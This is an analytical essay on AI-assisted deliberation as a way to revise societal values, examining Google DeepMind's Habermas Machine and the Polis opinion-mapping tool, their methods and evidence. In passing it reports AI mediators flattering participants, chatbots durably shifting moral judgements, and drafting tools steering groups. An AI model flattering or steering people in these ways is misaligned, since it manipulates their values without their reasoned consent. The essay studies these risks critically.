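# AI-assisted human deliberation as a way to revise society's values

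## Why values need revising, and what AI help could mean

In AI-assisted deliberation, people use artificial intelligence to help them weigh a public question together, but they make the decision themselves. The AI may draft a text for the group to accept or reject, sort thousands of comments to show where people agree, or ask someone questions as they think through a problem. These tools can help with ordinary policy questions. A more ambitious use is value revision, which means changing what a person or society believes matters, rather than an opinion on one policy.

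### Moral uncertainty

The motive for revising values is moral uncertainty, since people may be wrong about what matters without knowing it. Williams (2015) gives two arguments that this is true of us in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*. The first, an induction from history, is that nearly every earlier society did grave wrong while thinking well of itself, so it would be surprising if ours were the first to get everything right. The Romans, for example, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and owned slaves. The second argument is about probability. Suppose a society is 95% confident, on each of 15 independent questions such as abortion, world poverty or imprisonment, that its practice is not a moral catastrophe. It should then be only about 46% confident ($0.95^{15}$) that it has made no catastrophic mistake on any of them.

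The figure depends heavily on the independence assumption, because moral judgements that rest on shared premises tend to be right or wrong together. If this were true of all 15, the figure would go back up to 95%. Williams thinks the true list is much longer than 15 and that many items deserve less than 95% confidence, both of which would lower the figure. The exact number matters little, because Williams has in mind wrongs that affect something like a million people a year, and a society that put the chance of one at only one in five would still have strong reason to look for it.

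Williams points out that hedging against moral mistakes works only in a limited range of cases. A person unsure about the moral standing of animals can stop eating meat, but a country can punish criminals too harshly or too leniently, and no level of punishment is safe against both errors. Nor can anyone hedge against a mistake that nobody has thought of. He therefore recommends developing the general capacities to find moral mistakes and to act once they are found. As a warning, he cites the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861. Had the states ratified it, it would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject.

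Williams writes for moral realists, who think moral claims can be true regardless of what anyone believes. A reader who rejects realism can still accept a weaker version of the argument, which is that people come to see their earlier values as mistaken, and most would rather live in a society that can respond when that happens.

### Who should do the revising

People could revise their values themselves by deliberation, which means weighing reasons with others before deciding. In the introduction to *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical*, an interview with James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, Moscrop (2025) claims that real cases of such deliberation have reduced polarisation and deepened public judgement. The people who hold the resulting values have at least helped to reach them. But good deliberation takes time, money and organisation,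 and few people ever get to take part.

Or people could leave the answer to AI. A sufficiently capable system might work out what a society would conclude after long reflection, and the society might then adopt that conclusion. (AI delegates, which speak or vote for particular people, are a partial version of this.) This would be fast, and the system could take in more evidence than any assembly. But the society could end up living by conclusions that its members do not hold and could not defend. Williams makes the related point that moral knowledge in general does no good unless it spreads beyond a few experts to the people who make the decisions.

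*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, argues that human values are malleable, and that AI systems should neither change them illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. A system that took today's values as its permanent target would prevent such changes even if it served those values perfectly.

The middle path uses AI to help people reflect but leaves the weighing and deciding to them. That division is harder to maintain in practice than in theory. If an AI writes the four texts a group votes on, the group decides, but the AI has already ruled out every other text. Much of the dispute over the proposal is about this kind of help.

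### Fishkin's trilemma

The usual reason for wanting AI help is a problem Fishkin calls the trilemma of democratic reform. He names three goals that a democracy should have: political equality (everyone's view counts the same), mass participation, and deliberation. He claims that familiar institutions can achieve any two of them, but that doing so routinely undermines the third.

A national election provides equality and participation without much deliberation. Each vote counts equally and millions of people vote, but a single vote almost never changes the outcome, so a voter has little incentive to spend weeks studying the issues.

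An open public meeting allows participation and deliberation but lacks equality. Anyone may come and the discussion can be serious, but those who come are disproportionately people with spare time and a strong interest in the subject, and their conclusions reflect that.

The Deliberative Poll, Fishkin's own format, provides equality and deliberation but not participation. Organisers survey a random sample of the population, give them balanced information and a weekend of small-group discussions and sessions with competing experts, then ask the same questions again. One such poll in Japan considered a proposal to move state pensions into individual investment funds. Support fell from 69% before the discussions to 29% after. The participants had thought hard, and each citizen had had an equal chance of selection, but the rest of Japan had not taken part. The same is true of a citizens' assembly,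 a group that organisers choose by lot to mirror a population and that learns about an issue, discusses it and makes recommendations.

The gap is worse for values than for policy. A few hundred people can recommend a pension law on behalf of a country, and a parliament can pass it, but they cannot change what everyone else values. For a society to revise its own values, a large part of it has to do some of the thinking.

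Fishkin thinks the trilemma can be overcome. He proposes Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the state would pay citizens to deliberate in small local groups. That would take hundreds of thousands of groups, far more than trained moderators could serve, so his Stanford colleagues have built an automated moderator for online discussion. Most of the interest in using AI for deliberation has the same basis, which is that software can cheaply do the expensive parts: reading, summarising, drafting and moderating.

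The tools fall into four kinds:

- A drafting mediator takes in participants' views and proposes a group statement, a text that they might all accept; Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the best-known example.
- An opinion map collects votes or comments from many people and displays where groups agree and differ.
- A reflection assistant questions, informs or challenges one person at a time, and leaves the talking with other people to that person.
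- Assembly support does jobs around a human meeting, such as transcribing, summarising, explaining evidence or keeping speaking time fair.

### A value, an opinion and a compromise

All of these tools can produce a result that looks like value revision but isn't. By Williams's rough calculation from 2012 data, at least one and a half million people in American prisons would be free if the country imprisoned people at the rate of Britain, Canada or Mexico. A participant named Ruth, for example, might join a discussion of imprisonment believing that criminals should suffer in proportion to what they did, and that the prison population is about right.

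Ruth might read evidence that many inmates are serving far longer terms than their crimes deserve, and decide that the number of prisoners should fall. She would then have changed her opinion because of a value she still holds, that punishment should be proportionate. If she instead came to think that suffering is never good in itself and that only preventing crime can justify prison, she would have revised her value. Her opinion could stay the same if she also believes that imprisoning this many people prevents a lot of crime. Or she might sign a statement that calls only for the early release of elderly prisoners, because it is the most the group will agree on and she wants something to come of the day. She would then have accepted a compromise without changing her value or her opinion.

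The Japanese pension result counts as a change of opinion. Fishkin attributes the 40-point drop to participants realising that they would bear the investment risk of their own retirement. People who had always wanted a secure old age would have responded the same way, so even a drop this large need not involve any change in values.

Asking people directly does not settle the matter either, because the words they use are ambiguous. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) discusses slogans such as "Abolish the Police" and "Family Values", which appear when researchers ask people to state their values in free text. Such a slogan may only signal which side someone is on, or it may be shorthand for a worked-out position on community safety or child welfare. Endorsement, a participant's rating of how far they agree with a group statement, has a similar weakness, because Ruth could give the same high score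 in all three of her cases.

### Four tests of genuine revision

We therefore need criteria to distinguish revision from changes that only resemble it. The four below are working tests for comparing tools, not an established scale. They draw on philosophical writing about manipulation and legitimate value change, which concerns how a value changed rather than whether the new value is good.

1. The change answers to reasons.
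2. The person can trace how their view was represented, and can contest it.
3. The change lasts, and can be undone.
4. A differently built but equally fair tool would not have led elsewhere.

A change of view responds to reasons if some consideration produced it and the person would reconsider on learning that the consideration was false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) reports Moti Gorin's proposal that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and that the target may still be reasoning while it happens. Feelings can be part of responding to reasons. The Golden Rule asks people to imagine being on the receiving end, and the entry calls it hard to believe that every such appeal is manipulative. Ruth's change responds to reasons if she softens because a former inmate has accurately described solitary confinement,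 but not if she softens because the rest of the table has agreed and is looking at her.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in the everyday use of language models, uses similar criteria. It does not count an exchange as distorting someone's values when the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents them. It also exempts cases where the AI helps a user put into words a value they already held, which is useful but is not revision under the definition above. The reliance on feeling is a weakness, because someone whom a chatbot had flattered into a new view might well feel that it was authentically theirs. This is one reason to look beyond the person's own report.

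Tracing and contesting deal with influence that people cannot see. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, whose account is discussed in the encyclopedia's entry, define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Suppose Ruth writes that victims' families deserve a say in release decisions, and the group statement mentions only "community concerns". She should be able to find out what happened to her point and have it restored. But a fully transparent process can still fail on reasons, because according to the entry, nagging and peer pressure are manipulative even though they are visible.

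Durability is the easiest of these things to measure, but it proves little on its own. In the experiment behind *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), conversations with a chatbot made people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient, and the shift was still there 14 days later. The paper presents this as a warning about persuasion. A revision of values should last longer than a few days, but a shift that lasts two weeks may still be only the result of effective persuasion.

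The second half of the test is therefore that the new value should last because the person still finds the reasons for it good. They should be able to slow the process down, stop it, or return to their old view when new considerations come up. A society's institutions should leave the same options open. Williams criticises the constitutional amendment that established Prohibition because it wrote the alcohol ban into the Constitution, where later and better-informed legislators could not simply repeal it. He recommends sunset clauses, under which a policy lapses unless people who have lived with it choose to renew it.

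The comparison with another tool is meant to catch steering, which means moving people towards a result through features of the tool rather than through reasons they have weighed. The encyclopedia's entry cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate. Both descriptions are true and a surgeon has to start with one of them, but if the patient's choice changes with the wording, the wording determined it. Order and selection can have a similar effect. The political scientist William Riker called this "heresthetic", or "structuring the world so you can win", and had in mind devices such as gerrymanders and poison-pill amendments, which work without changing anyone's mind.

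Steering in this sense can happen without anyone intending it. The entry describes an algorithm that tries out versions of an interface and keeps whichever produces more of some target behaviour. It could settle on methods that we would call manipulative if a person used them. Philosophers disagree about whether to call that manipulation. Michael Klenk's view comes closest to the concern here. He holds that influencing people without caring whether the method reveals reasons to them is enough to count as manipulation.

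The tool comparison is the hardest of the four to carry out. It requires running two tools on the same question with similar groups. The groups would differ somewhat even with the same tool, so only a gap larger than that ordinary variation is evidence against either tool. People can also disagree about what "equally fair" means. One tool might select the statement with the highest average support, and another the statement that its strongest opponent minds least. Both approaches are defensible, and on prison numbers they could easily produce different texts. Neither tool need be defective in that case, but somebody chose between two ideas of fairness before the discussion began, and the participants should know who made that choice.

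## The case for AI mediators that draft group statements

The Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's drafting mediator, is named after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) argues from those results that AI mediation could ease Fishkin's trilemma.

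### Why mediate in private

In the early 2000s, critics of the American system for allocating donated kidneys asked whether it discriminated against the elderly and ignored medical urgency. Public consultations eventually led to a new formula that weighs ten variables, and doctors and patient groups praised it. Tessler and colleagues open their 2026 paper with this case because the public did the work well, and the only serious limitation was that the process took 20 years.

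Open discussion has problems besides slowness. Some people speak more than others, some exaggerate their views to gain leverage, and some hide opinions the group might dislike. To avoid this, mediators in disputes can use caucus mediation, in which they meet each party privately and then propose terms that everyone might accept. A human mediator could do this for five people but not for a thousand. The Habermas Machine does the same thing in writing. Participants never address one another, so nobody can dominate and nobody has to defend an unpopular view in front of the group.

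The developers acknowledge that privacy has costs. Participants miss one another's nonverbal cues and have little chance to build trust or empathy. At a public talk that The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) summarises, Tessler himself called the approach "minimally deliberative". (Whether it is deliberation at all is a separate dispute, to which Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, contributes.)

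A private mediator can also flatter people. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI and human mediators talked privately with people before a negotiation. About 37% of the AI's messages contained affirming content, compared with 19% of the human mediators' messages. People who had talked to the AI then rated their issues as slightly more important than before (+0.20), while people who had talked to a human rated them as less important (−0.36). The Habermas Machine may avoid this problem because it does not chat with participants. The risk would grow if designers added the one-to-one AI coaching that the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues proposes. That paper warns that any AI that builds rapport with people creates a risk of manipulation.

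The developers want the machine to help people find common ground, by which they mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily holding them as deep beliefs. The common ground could even be that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. They regard the machine's output as a proposal for people to criticise, amend or reject, and do not intend it to become binding policy by itself. Because this aim is modest, the case for using the machine to revise values depends on what happens to participants during the process.

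### How the Habermas Machine works

A group discusses three questions in about an hour. Most are policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Participants rate their position on each question before the session and again after it. For each question:

1. Each participant takes five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. The machine produces several candidate group statements.
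3. Participants rate and rank the candidates, and a ranked-choice election picks a winner.
4. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winner.
5. The machine drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner.
6. Participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the best of them and the first winner.

Participants know that an algorithm writes the statements, but they don't see the election it simulates before showing them any. A 70-billion-parameter language model called Chinchilla writes 16 drafts. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model then uses each participant's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. An aggregation rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks one draft. It prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, though other rules would reflect other ideas of fairness.

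The reward model learned from rankings that earlier participants had made. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. If $r_i(s)$ is the score that the model gives statement $s$ for person $i$, the predicted probability that this person prefers $s$ to another statement $t$ is

$$P_i(s \succ t) = \frac{e^{r_i(s)}}{e^{r_i(s)} + e^{r_i(t)}}$$

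If two statements have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises it to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's actual choices. The model therefore learns to score statements by how much the group's members will like them, and no one tells it at any stage which statements are right, wise or accurate.

The machine runs a separate simulated election to choose each candidate statement it shows. In the standard version, participants see four candidates, according to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the study's supplementary materials. The machine therefore generates 64 drafts for each round of voting, and participants see only the four winners.

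### Two discussions

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of the text that an earlier version of the system, which had no critique round, produced. The researchers picked it at random from cases where a group of three had disagreed. The question was "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?"

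- One participant thought the higher limits were fine, but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced to prevent accidents.
- Another wanted lower limits because they would cut pollution, fuel use, tyre particles and deaths without making journeys much longer.
- The last thought the limits were mostly fine, and liked the existing reductions near schools and parks.

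The group statement begins, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate." It then calls for stricter enforcement where there are many pedestrians, such as near schools, and for more education about how driving fast affects fuel efficiency and pollution.

All three participants could probably accept this statement. But it leaves out the conclusion of the participant who wanted lower limits, and uses some of that participant's reasons to support an education campaign that nobody had asked for. Two participants had mentioned accidents or deaths, and the statement includes neither.

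Machine drafting can also introduce ideas. The explainer *Habermas Machine* recounts a session from the 2024 study on whether voting should be compulsory. The winning first statement conceded some benefits but came down mainly against compulsion, and proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout. None of the participants had suggested this. The revised statements changed only minor details. Four of the five participants finished by agreeing that the government should not fine people for not voting, while the fifth still dissented and had stopped contributing by the critique phase. (The researchers were comparing four versions of the system in this session, and a version without the simulated election wrote the winning revision.)

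A good human mediator also suggests options that the parties have missed, and Tessler and colleagues (2026) count this as a possible strength of AI mediation. But this means a group can converge on a position that the AI introduced.

### Whose opinions the statements reflect

A system optimized for approval might learn to write pleasant text that anyone would agree with. Bakker and colleagues checked for this in 2022 by sometimes leaving one or two people's opinions out of the drafting without telling them. They found that the statements did depend on whose opinions were included. The excluded people agreed with the statements less than the included people did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73), though both groups rated the quality of the writing about the same.

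However, people whose opinions the machine had never received agreed with the statement only about half a point less than people whose opinions it had used, so they would have had little reason to suspect that theirs were missing. A high endorsement score is therefore weak evidence that a person's view is in the text, and people need some other way to trace and contest how the machine has represented them.

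The 2024 version added a round in which participants critique the first winning statement and the machine revises it. Across the three main groups of experiments, with 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the first winner 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether they preferred it only because they had put more work into it, Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment with 245 people, in which the machine used the critiques for some revisions but not for others. Participants ranked the revisions that used their critiques higher, even after the researchers controlled for length.

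Participants still cannot see what the reward model predicted about them. If it wrongly predicts the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, for example, the simulated election will misrepresent them even if the counting rule is fair. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predictions during the session so that they can correct mistakes. This would improve tracing more than any feature of the version they tested.

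### The machine against human mediators

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement their group preferred. In every round, the other members saw one statement from the human and one from the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

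This experiment had no critique round, so it compared only first drafts and did not test how well a human would have done with the group's feedback. The machine's statements were also longer, at about 126 words compared with 105 for the human statements, but participants still endorsed them more once the researchers controlled for length.

Raters who had taken no part in the discussions found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and more logical. They also thought the statements captured the majority's view better and were less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. People seem to have preferred the machine's statements mostly because they were better written and sounded more neutral.

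In a letter summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective, and may have misunderstood how much depended on design choices such as the ranking method. If so, participants endorsed the statements partly because they trusted the system, and not only because of what the statements said.

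A 12-point lead over amateurs is also weak evidence of how the machine would compare with professional mediators. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed and scale than on this lead, since the machine needed seconds and the humans needed several minutes.

### Whether groups became less divided

Tessler and colleagues tested whether people's opinions changed by calculating group agreement, the percentage of members on one side of the original question minus the percentage on the other. If 80% agree that taxes are too high and 20% disagree, group agreement is 60 points. An evenly split group scores 0. Endorsing the group statement does not automatically raise the score, because the score is based on members' positions on the original question.

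Group agreement rose by about 8 points on average after mediation. In a group of five, one person changing sides to turn a 3–2 split into a 4–1 split adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person changing sides in every five discussions. Taipei Times (2024) describes it as four people in 100 switching on an evenly divided topic. The share of groups in which everyone was on the same side, however weakly, rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in one set of experiments and by similar amounts in the other two.

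Participants reported no change of view on 60.3% of rounds, said they had moved closer to the group on 30.1%, and said they had moved in some other way on 4.6%. But on 66.6% of rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current perspective better than their original written opinion. So on at least 26.9% of rounds (60.3 + 66.6 − 100), they preferred the group's text to their own despite reporting no change of view, perhaps because it was better written or more complete.

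Participants who endorsed the final statement more strongly ended up closer to where the rest of their group had started. Tessler and colleagues take this to suggest that a good statement allowed people to shift their views. The causation could also run the other way, because someone already moving towards the group's view will probably like its statement more.

#### The groups that only read

To test whether people converged just because they had learned what the others thought, the researchers had 372 people in 75 groups read and rate one another's opinions instead of statements from the machine. Agreement in these groups did not change significantly (−0.5 points, P = 0.64), and the difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant (P = 0.006).

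This is the best evidence that mediation has an effect. People in the control groups read one another's arguments in the original words and did not converge, while people in the mediated groups converged after receiving those arguments second-hand, in a text that the machine had optimised for their approval. The change must therefore have come from the drafted text and the chance to criticise it.

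The text may have helped people take in reasons they would otherwise have skimmed. It may also have shown them which view the group was moving towards, or offered wording so mild that it was easy to agree with. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and the change would pass the first test of genuine revision only if people were responding to the reasons.

Tessler and colleagues reply that none of this is unique to AI. In an exploratory analysis, they found that views converged to a similar degree in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. They conclude that the cause may be caucus mediation itself. If that is right, the machine does better on the fourth test, since a differently built mediator would have produced much the same result. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers selected rounds in which the group liked the human's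 statement, and participants had also read the machine's statement in those rounds. A clean comparison would have some groups see only human drafts.

The control groups also did not talk; they only read each other's opinions. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), groups held discussions after different kinds of preparation, and the gap between their most extreme members narrowed in every condition, including the control. So having an AI draft a statement does better than silent reading, but nobody has shown that it does better than an ordinary conversation.

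### Minority views

A mediator that seeks broad approval could get most of the way by pleasing the majority. To check, Tessler and colleagues measured where each text stood on its question. They used a sentence encoder, a program that turns a text into a vector (here a list of 768 numbers) so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. For every question they encoded a plain "yes" statement and a plain "no" statement and drew a line between the two. If $y$ and $n$ are the vectors for yes and no, the position of a text with vector $t$ is, up to scaling,

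$$p(t) = \frac{(t - n)\cdot(y - n)}{\lVert y - n \rVert^2}$$

which is 0 at the plain "no" and 1 at the plain "yes". The positions of people's written opinions correlated with their own ratings at 0.64, so the method captures a good deal of what people meant, though far from all of it.

By this measure, 96% of group statements lay between the most opposed opinions in the group. The researchers then estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the text. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a matching weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critique round, that weight rose to 0.36, probably because the first statement suits the majority, the minority objects, and the machine then revises the statement toward the minority's view.

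People moved towards the majority, the opposite direction to the text. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority side grew in 20% to 26%. More than twice as many people were outside the minority as in it, so the minority would have gained more often if everyone had been equally likely to switch. The researchers found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far its members moved towards the majority, so the cause is unclear. The majority may have had better arguments, or people may have guessed from the statements which side was larger and followed it.

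### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants in these experiments came from an online crowdsourcing platform. For a more representative test, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, to select 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. The participants met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. The sessions covered only the discussion part of an assembly, with no expert testimony or fact-finding phase.

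Group agreement rose as it had before. Because every group discussed the same nine questions, the researchers could also see whether separate groups moved the same way. On five questions they did, to some extent:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
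| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

Only the results for prison and asylum are strong (P < 0.001). The analysis was exploratory, and testing nine questions at the usual 5% threshold gives a 37% chance of at least one false positive even if there were no real effects. Opinion on Brexit did not change. Opposition to universal free childcare rose from 33% to 41%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

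The prison question is the one Ruth faced in the earlier example. A 15-point rise is large for an hour-long session that also covered two other questions. But a position rating cannot show whether someone like Ruth changed her opinion, revised her value or only accepted a compromise.

#### Did the machine push them?

The same model wrote statements for every group, so a bias towards one answer could have pushed every group that way. Support for national pride rose along with support for asylum seekers, which is evidence against a consistent left-wing or right-wing bias, but the model could still be biased in different directions on different questions.

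Tessler and colleagues tested for this with a bias score. For each group and question, they calculated the fraction of the machine's statements that fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion, using the yes–no line described above. A score of 0.5 would mean that the statements were split evenly between the two sides. They then checked whether groups with higher scores had more members who changed their view to "agree". They found no evidence of an effect (estimated slope $b = 0.11$, standard error 0.07, $P = 0.152$) and concluded that this counts against AI bias as the cause of the shifts.

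The 95% confidence interval is more informative than the P value:

$$0.11 \pm 1.98 \times 0.07 \approx -0.03 \text{ to } 0.25$$

(The reported test statistic of 1.44 implies a standard error nearer 0.076 before rounding, which widens the interval slightly, to between −0.04 and 0.26.)

If both quantities are simple proportions, as the description suggests, then moving from a group that saw no agree-leaning statements to one that saw only agree-leaning statements would change the share of members switching to "agree" by between −3 and +25 percentage points. At the usual level of confidence, we can therefore rule out a machine whose lean largely determines where people end up, but not one that pushes them moderately. Suppose that 70% of the statements on some question leaned towards "agree", compared with 50% from an even-handed machine. At the best estimate, the extra lean would move 2% of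 participants ($0.2 \times 0.11$). At the top of the interval it would move 5%, which is as large as the total shift on net zero and a third of the shift on prisons.

The study was also too small to detect effects of this size reliably. With a standard error of 0.07, the true slope would have to be about 0.2 for the test to have an 80% chance of finding it. The position scores are noisy as well, and noise in a predictor usually pulls the estimated slope towards zero. And if the machine had leaned by a similar amount in every group, the scores would have varied little, making the lean hard for this test to detect.

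A more basic limitation is that the bias score records only which side of the median a statement is on. The speed-limit statement above left out road deaths. A statement could be exactly at the median and still influence people by giving one side's best argument and leaving out the other's.

The most direct check would have been to have some groups in the assembly discuss the same nine questions without the machine, but none did. Tessler and colleagues can therefore say only that their test is evidence against AI bias as the explanation for the shifts. In their abstract, they claim that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI", which a null result of this size cannot establish.

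### From five people to a thousand

These experiments have no known independent replication, and the Habermas Machine has no known use in a real public decision. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reuses opinions that participants wrote in 2023 but does not bring new groups together. The closest new evidence comes from *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), which concerns disputes between people with opposed interests. Negative emotion fell after an AI mediator's messages but not significantly after a human mediator's, and the AI helped people find larger joint gains where the dispute allowed them. Settling a dispute is a different task from agreeing on public values, so this evidence supports AI mediation in general more than the Habermas Machine.

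The technology has also changed since the researchers ran their sessions in 2023 with Chinchilla, a model from 2022. Their small, specially trained reward model did predict people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model that was given only instructions. But a current model would probably write better statements, and it might also be better at changing people's views. The researchers tested only their own model for bias, so a new model would need its own test.

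No group in the experiments had more than five participants giving opinions, so the claim about scale is a forecast. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues note that newer models can take in far more text at once, but they doubt that putting a thousand opinions into one prompt would be enough. A statement written to win approval from so many people might be short and bland, and nobody could easily check whether the model had invented some of the opinions in it.

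They propose working in layers instead. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement of common ground for each table. It would then treat those statements as opinions and write one statement for each group of ten tables, and finally one for all ten groups, for a total of 111. Residents could read the statements at every level and see where a point had been dropped, which would be much harder with a single summary of a thousand opinions.

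Drafting in layers can let a minority decide the outcome, as electoral districts can. If six of ten people can settle a table's statement, six of ten tables a cluster's, and six of ten clusters the final text, then in the worst case 216 residents ($6 \times 6 \times 6$) could decide for a thousand. Random seating makes this very unlikely, and the machine looks for compromises rather than just counting majorities. But a view held by a few people at every table could still be lost in any of the three rounds of drafting. The experiments with five people measured only one layer, so they can't show how much of the minority's influence would remain after three.

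The layered scheme would involve all thousand residents, but it would not speed up their thinking. *Habermolt* (2026), which describes a later system in the same line of work, points out that AI mediation saves time for the mediator but not for the participants, who must still read, write and come back for the next round.

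## The case for mapping opinion at large scale

An opinion map takes up much less of people's time than a mediator does. Participants read short statements that others have written and click agree, disagree or pass, for as long as they like. Software then shows who voted alike and which statements found support on all sides. The best-known tool of this kind is Polis, an open-source web application whose development began in 2012. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that the median participant cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes.

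Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) argue in *Polis* for the tool they built. In an ordinary poll, whoever writes the questions controls the agenda, but Polis participants can write their own statements. They cannot reply to one another, which leaves little room for trolling. The output describes where a public agrees and differs, and people draw their own conclusions. Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, including Audrey Tang, who became Taiwan's digital minister in 2016, discuss the country's early use of Polis in *vTaiwan*. They present the aim as "rough consensus" on national issues.

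The Habermas Machine could propose a measure that no participant had suggested. The original Polis cannot, because it works only on votes and does no language processing. Its method would still work if the statements were pictures.

### From votes to a map

A convener, often a government or a civic group, opens a conversation with a broad question and some statements to start people off. Then:

1. Participants vote on statements one at a time and can add their own.
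2. The software puts the votes in a matrix, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agree is 1, disagree is −1 and pass is 0. It generally leaves out people with fewer than seven votes.
3. It fills each blank with the average vote on that statement. If seven of ten voters agreed, two disagreed and one passed, everyone who never saw the statement gets 0.5.
4. Principal component analysis reduces the matrix to two dimensions. It finds the direction in which voters differ most, then the next most important direction at right angles to it, so that each person becomes a point on a flat map.
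5. K-means clustering sorts the points into groups. It assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats. Polis tries two to five groups and picks the number that separates the points best.
6. The software lists the statements that most distinguish each group, and those that all the groups tend to accept.

Filling in missing votes with averages pulls people who have cast few votes towards the middle of the map. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's distance from the centre by $\sqrt{C/C_p}$, where $C$ is the number of statements and $C_p$ is the number the person has voted on. Someone who has voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre. Small and colleagues call their handling of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc". Grossi (2026) adds in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*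 that principal component analysis was not designed for binary data like these.

### Agreement across groups

Polis can rank statements by group-informed consensus, which is high only when every group tends to agree. This is a form of bridging, the general name for ranking things by their support across groups that usually differ. If $A_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agreed with a statement and $N_g$ is the number in that group who voted on it, the score is

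$$\prod_{g} \frac{A_g + 1}{N_g + 2}$$

Each fraction estimates the chance that a member of that group agrees. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody has voted, and keep one or two early votes from being treated as certainty. A pass counts as a vote but not as an agreement.

Suppose there are two groups, of 60 and 40 people, and everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Agree in group of 60 | Agree in group of 40 | Agree overall | Score |
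|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 58 | 12 | 70% | 59/62 × 13/42 ≈ 0.29 |
| Y | 39 | 26 | 65% | 40/62 × 27/42 ≈ 0.41 |

X would win a simple count, but Y ranks higher because it has majority support in both groups. Both groups count equally toward the score, even though one is smaller. Small and colleagues intend this to protect against the tyranny of the majority.

The same protection can work against moral progress. In a society divided over slavery, a call for abolition would have scored badly as long as one large group rejected it, however good the arguments were. The map would still have shown it as typical of the group that supported it, but a government that read only the consensus list would have missed it.

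A statement can also score high even if nobody cares much about it. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that a search for common ground should look for high approval on the salient parts of a discussion, since people may agree widely on points that hardly matter to the discussion. Small and colleagues planned to let participants mark statements as important to them.

### Taiwan's experience

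According to Participedia, the Taiwanese minister Jaclyn Tsai went to a hackathon in December 2014 run by g0v, a community of civic programmers, and asked for a platform where the whole nation could discuss policy. Volunteers built vTaiwan, a process that combines online consultation with face-to-face meetings and can end in legislation. Its best-known case is the 2015 consultation on whether and how to regulate Uber.

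Small and colleagues report that close to 2,000 people took part, including taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, though g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* gives more than 4,000. After moderation and the removal of people who had cast too few votes, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. The participants split into one group that favoured Uber and another that opposed it. The first dimension of the map captured 22% of the variation in votes and the second 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70%.

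Both groups nevertheless supported fair regulation and compulsory liability insurance for drivers. Some topics divided or united people depending on the wording. The anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. The groups disagreed about whether Uber's drivers were safer, but both treated safety as a top priority.

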